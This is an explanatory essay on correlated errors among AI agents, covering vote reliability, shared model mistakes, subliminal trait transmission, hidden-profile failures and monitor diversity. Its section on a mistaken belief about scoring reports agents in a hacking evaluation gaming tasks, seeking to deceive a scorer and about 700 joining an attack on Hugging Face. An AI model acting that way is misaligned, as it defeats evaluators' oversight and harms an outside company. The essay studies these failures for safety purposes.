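A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. If one agent publishes a test result that contradicts the group, the next agent to get a contrary result has equal evidence on both sides and follows its own test. Agents can avoid this kind of cascade by sending their measurements along with their choices. The bandit agents that recommend only an option's name avoid it by continuing to test the options they hear about.

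### The effective number of opinions

Agents can make the same choice without communicating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same underlying model, that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a separate writing exercise with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

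Identical names do little harm, but identical mistakes make a vote less informative. Suppose n agents judge a series of claims and each is right with probability p. Let r be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the agents fail on the same claims. The share of agents that are right then varies from claim to claim with a variance of

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

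For independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. A group with correlated errors therefore varies as much as a smaller independent group of size

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For 256 agents with r = 0.3, this is 256/(1 + 255 × 0.3) = 256/77.5 ≈ 3.3. The table gives the effective number for other cases:

| Agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
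| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that adding agents therefore can't make a vote reliable if the correlation persists. But the formula measures how much the vote varies, not how often the majority is right, so a group with 3.3 effective opinions won't necessarily be as accurate as three independent agents.

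### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

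Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and this will happen most often with accurate models.

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured agreement beyond what is expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were.

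Similar mistakes also distort the results when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

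Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

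An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But studies have found similar results in law, where answers depend less on opinion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

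### Hidden traits

Models can also pass on preferences through text that doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model then named that animal as its favourite more often.

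The effect depends on the two models sharing a common base. Cloud and colleagues proved a simple version for a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. If training has slightly changed the teacher, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about. This result does not hold for models that start with different weights.

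Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. In one test, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on numbers written by another copy that was told to love wolves. The trained copy mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, when it had the same standard opening instructions in training and testing, but in only 13% when the test left those instructions out. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. They tested only small open models, so they can't rule out a more robust effect in the commercial models that Cloud and colleagues also used.

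Agents usually don't train on the messages they exchange, but a weaker form of the effect occurs when they only read them. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, arranged six agents running Qwen2.5-7B in a chain. They told the first agent to favour a three-digit number that makes this model more likely to name a certain animal, such as 613 for lions. Each agent wrote a message to the next, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

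The preference weakened along the chain. Compared with conversations about random numbers, conversations about ten numbers linked to lions made the first agent 20 times as likely to name a lion, the second 6 times as likely and the last twice as likely. The increase in the last agent was statistically reliable for only three of the ten animals tested.

Weckbecker and colleagues also used numbers linked to true or false answers in a chain of three agents. The two kinds changed the last agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by only 0.4 percentage points on average, so the practical danger looks small so far. But reading the messages wouldn't reveal the link between 613 and lions, and recording each message's origin wouldn't remove it. A different model could pass the number on without acquiring the preference, because the link is specific to one model.

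### Do agents treat agreement as evidence?

A group can agree on the wrong option even when its members together have all the facts they need. Suppose four agents choose between settings X and Y. All four know the same two points in favour of X, and each also knows one point in favour of Y that the others don't. Each agent sees X ahead by two points to one, but the evidence as a whole favours Y by four points to two. If all four chose X in a first vote, they would be counting the same two points four times.

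Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which discussed hiring, investment or property decisions and then voted. Groups running its model Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running its other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

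According to Anthropic, discussion converges on what every agent already knows. Agents either don't mention facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Failing to press them suggests that agents treat agreement as evidence, but the voting results don't distinguish between the two failures.

Agents can also trust a single source too much. In another experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle have caught the liar by comparing them. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. General scepticism would help against the liar but make a group even less likely to listen to the one member with the decisive fact. Agents need reasons to trust a particular claim, such as a measurement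 they can repeat.

### A mistaken belief about scoring

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills shared a belief that none of them could easily test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Many agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks.

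The agents did not rely on those answers because they had read a paper about the evaluation and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. The investigators believe OpenAI used no such check, so the answers would have passed. Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most of them hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Their mistaken belief about the check helped turn what could have been a simple cheat into an attack on another company.

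The number of agents that held this belief is a poor measure of how well supported it was. The belief came from a single paper, and about 95% of the agents involved ran the same model, so many of them would probably have misread the paper in the same way. The agent that started the board passed the belief to a successor, which then assigned work to many other agents.

The agents couldn't correct the mistake through normal experience either, because each one shut down as soon as it submitted an answer. Some agents gave up their own chances to send back information about the scorer. In the attempts that Wijk and colleagues traced to the end, the other agents learned part of the command that started the scorer, but not what the scorer would accept.

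A different belief on the same board did not last. When some agents' working environments unexpectedly reset, others suggested that the machines had run out of memory. This explanation lost support after some agents reported that their environments had reset while using little memory. The group could discard the theory because the affected agents survived the resets and could describe what they had seen.

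### Independent first attempts

Agents can prevent a cascade by testing a claim before they see one another's choices. In the earlier example, if the first 21 agents publish their own test results without looking at anyone else's, the majority of those results is wrong only 2.6% of the time, compared with 16% for a cascade. Later agents can then copy with more confidence. But those 21 agents give up the benefit of copying, so a group that wants independent results has to make sure some of its members keep producing them.

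Working separately doesn't remove errors that come from a common model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula for effective opinions to a single model that attempts the same mathematics problem eight times. With a correlation of 0.3, the eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones. The paper also finds that giving the attempts different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, does not help.

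### Different models

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), recommends that an agent's monitor should always be a different model, ideally from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 open models from five families. For two checkers that accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

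p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation r between their errors is 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. If r stays at 0.36 but each checker accepts only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of this size when they used simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. The average was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with a second type of classifier it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Choosing a second model from a different family therefore helps little if that model is less accurate.

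Votes among different models have also done little better than the best single model, and sometimes much worse. The table compares them for Kohli's three tasks, the Colombian law questions and *SLMJury* (2026), in which small models judged whether answers were correct:

| Task | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
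| Relations between sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Judging answers (best jury of three) | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Letting the judges debate didn't help either, as no debate in *SLMJury* beat its strongest member. However, the researchers could identify the best model because they had the correct answers. A network of peers usually doesn't have those answers, so a vote may still be better than trusting an agent picked at random.

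Choosing models that measurably differ works better than adding more models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the gains were modest. On one benchmark, wrong answers fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions. On the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they fell by 4.3 per 100, but correct answers also fell by 1.2 per 100 because the varied groups more often failed to reach a majority.

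A group can also give each model family one vote, rather than each agent. If ten of twelve agents run one model and each has a vote, that model's answer wins whenever its copies agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that one vote per family helps most when the families differ greatly in size, errors are more correlated within families than between them, and every family is right more often than not.

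If accepting a false claim would be especially harmful, the group can require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) offers a way to choose how large a majority to require, based on votes by 28 models. But when errors are correlated, even a very large committee still has some chance of being wrong. Unanimous verdicts in Kohli's panel were wrong 9% of the time.

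### Outside checks

A check adds the most when its result doesn't depend on what the agents believe, as with timing the image program or looking up a statute. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, 14 percentage points more than the majority vote. A reliable way to recognise the right answer could recover much of that difference. But the 98.4% figure is not impressive by itself, because 15 agents guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 99% of the time.

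Agents that can't look up or measure the answer can at least search for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody needs to know the right answer to detect it.

For example, suppose two models agree on a false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim as well. The check finds six shared errors but misses the other four. Agents that consistently rate batches of 32 as faster than batches of 64 will pass it every time, so someone still has to run the program with both batch sizes.
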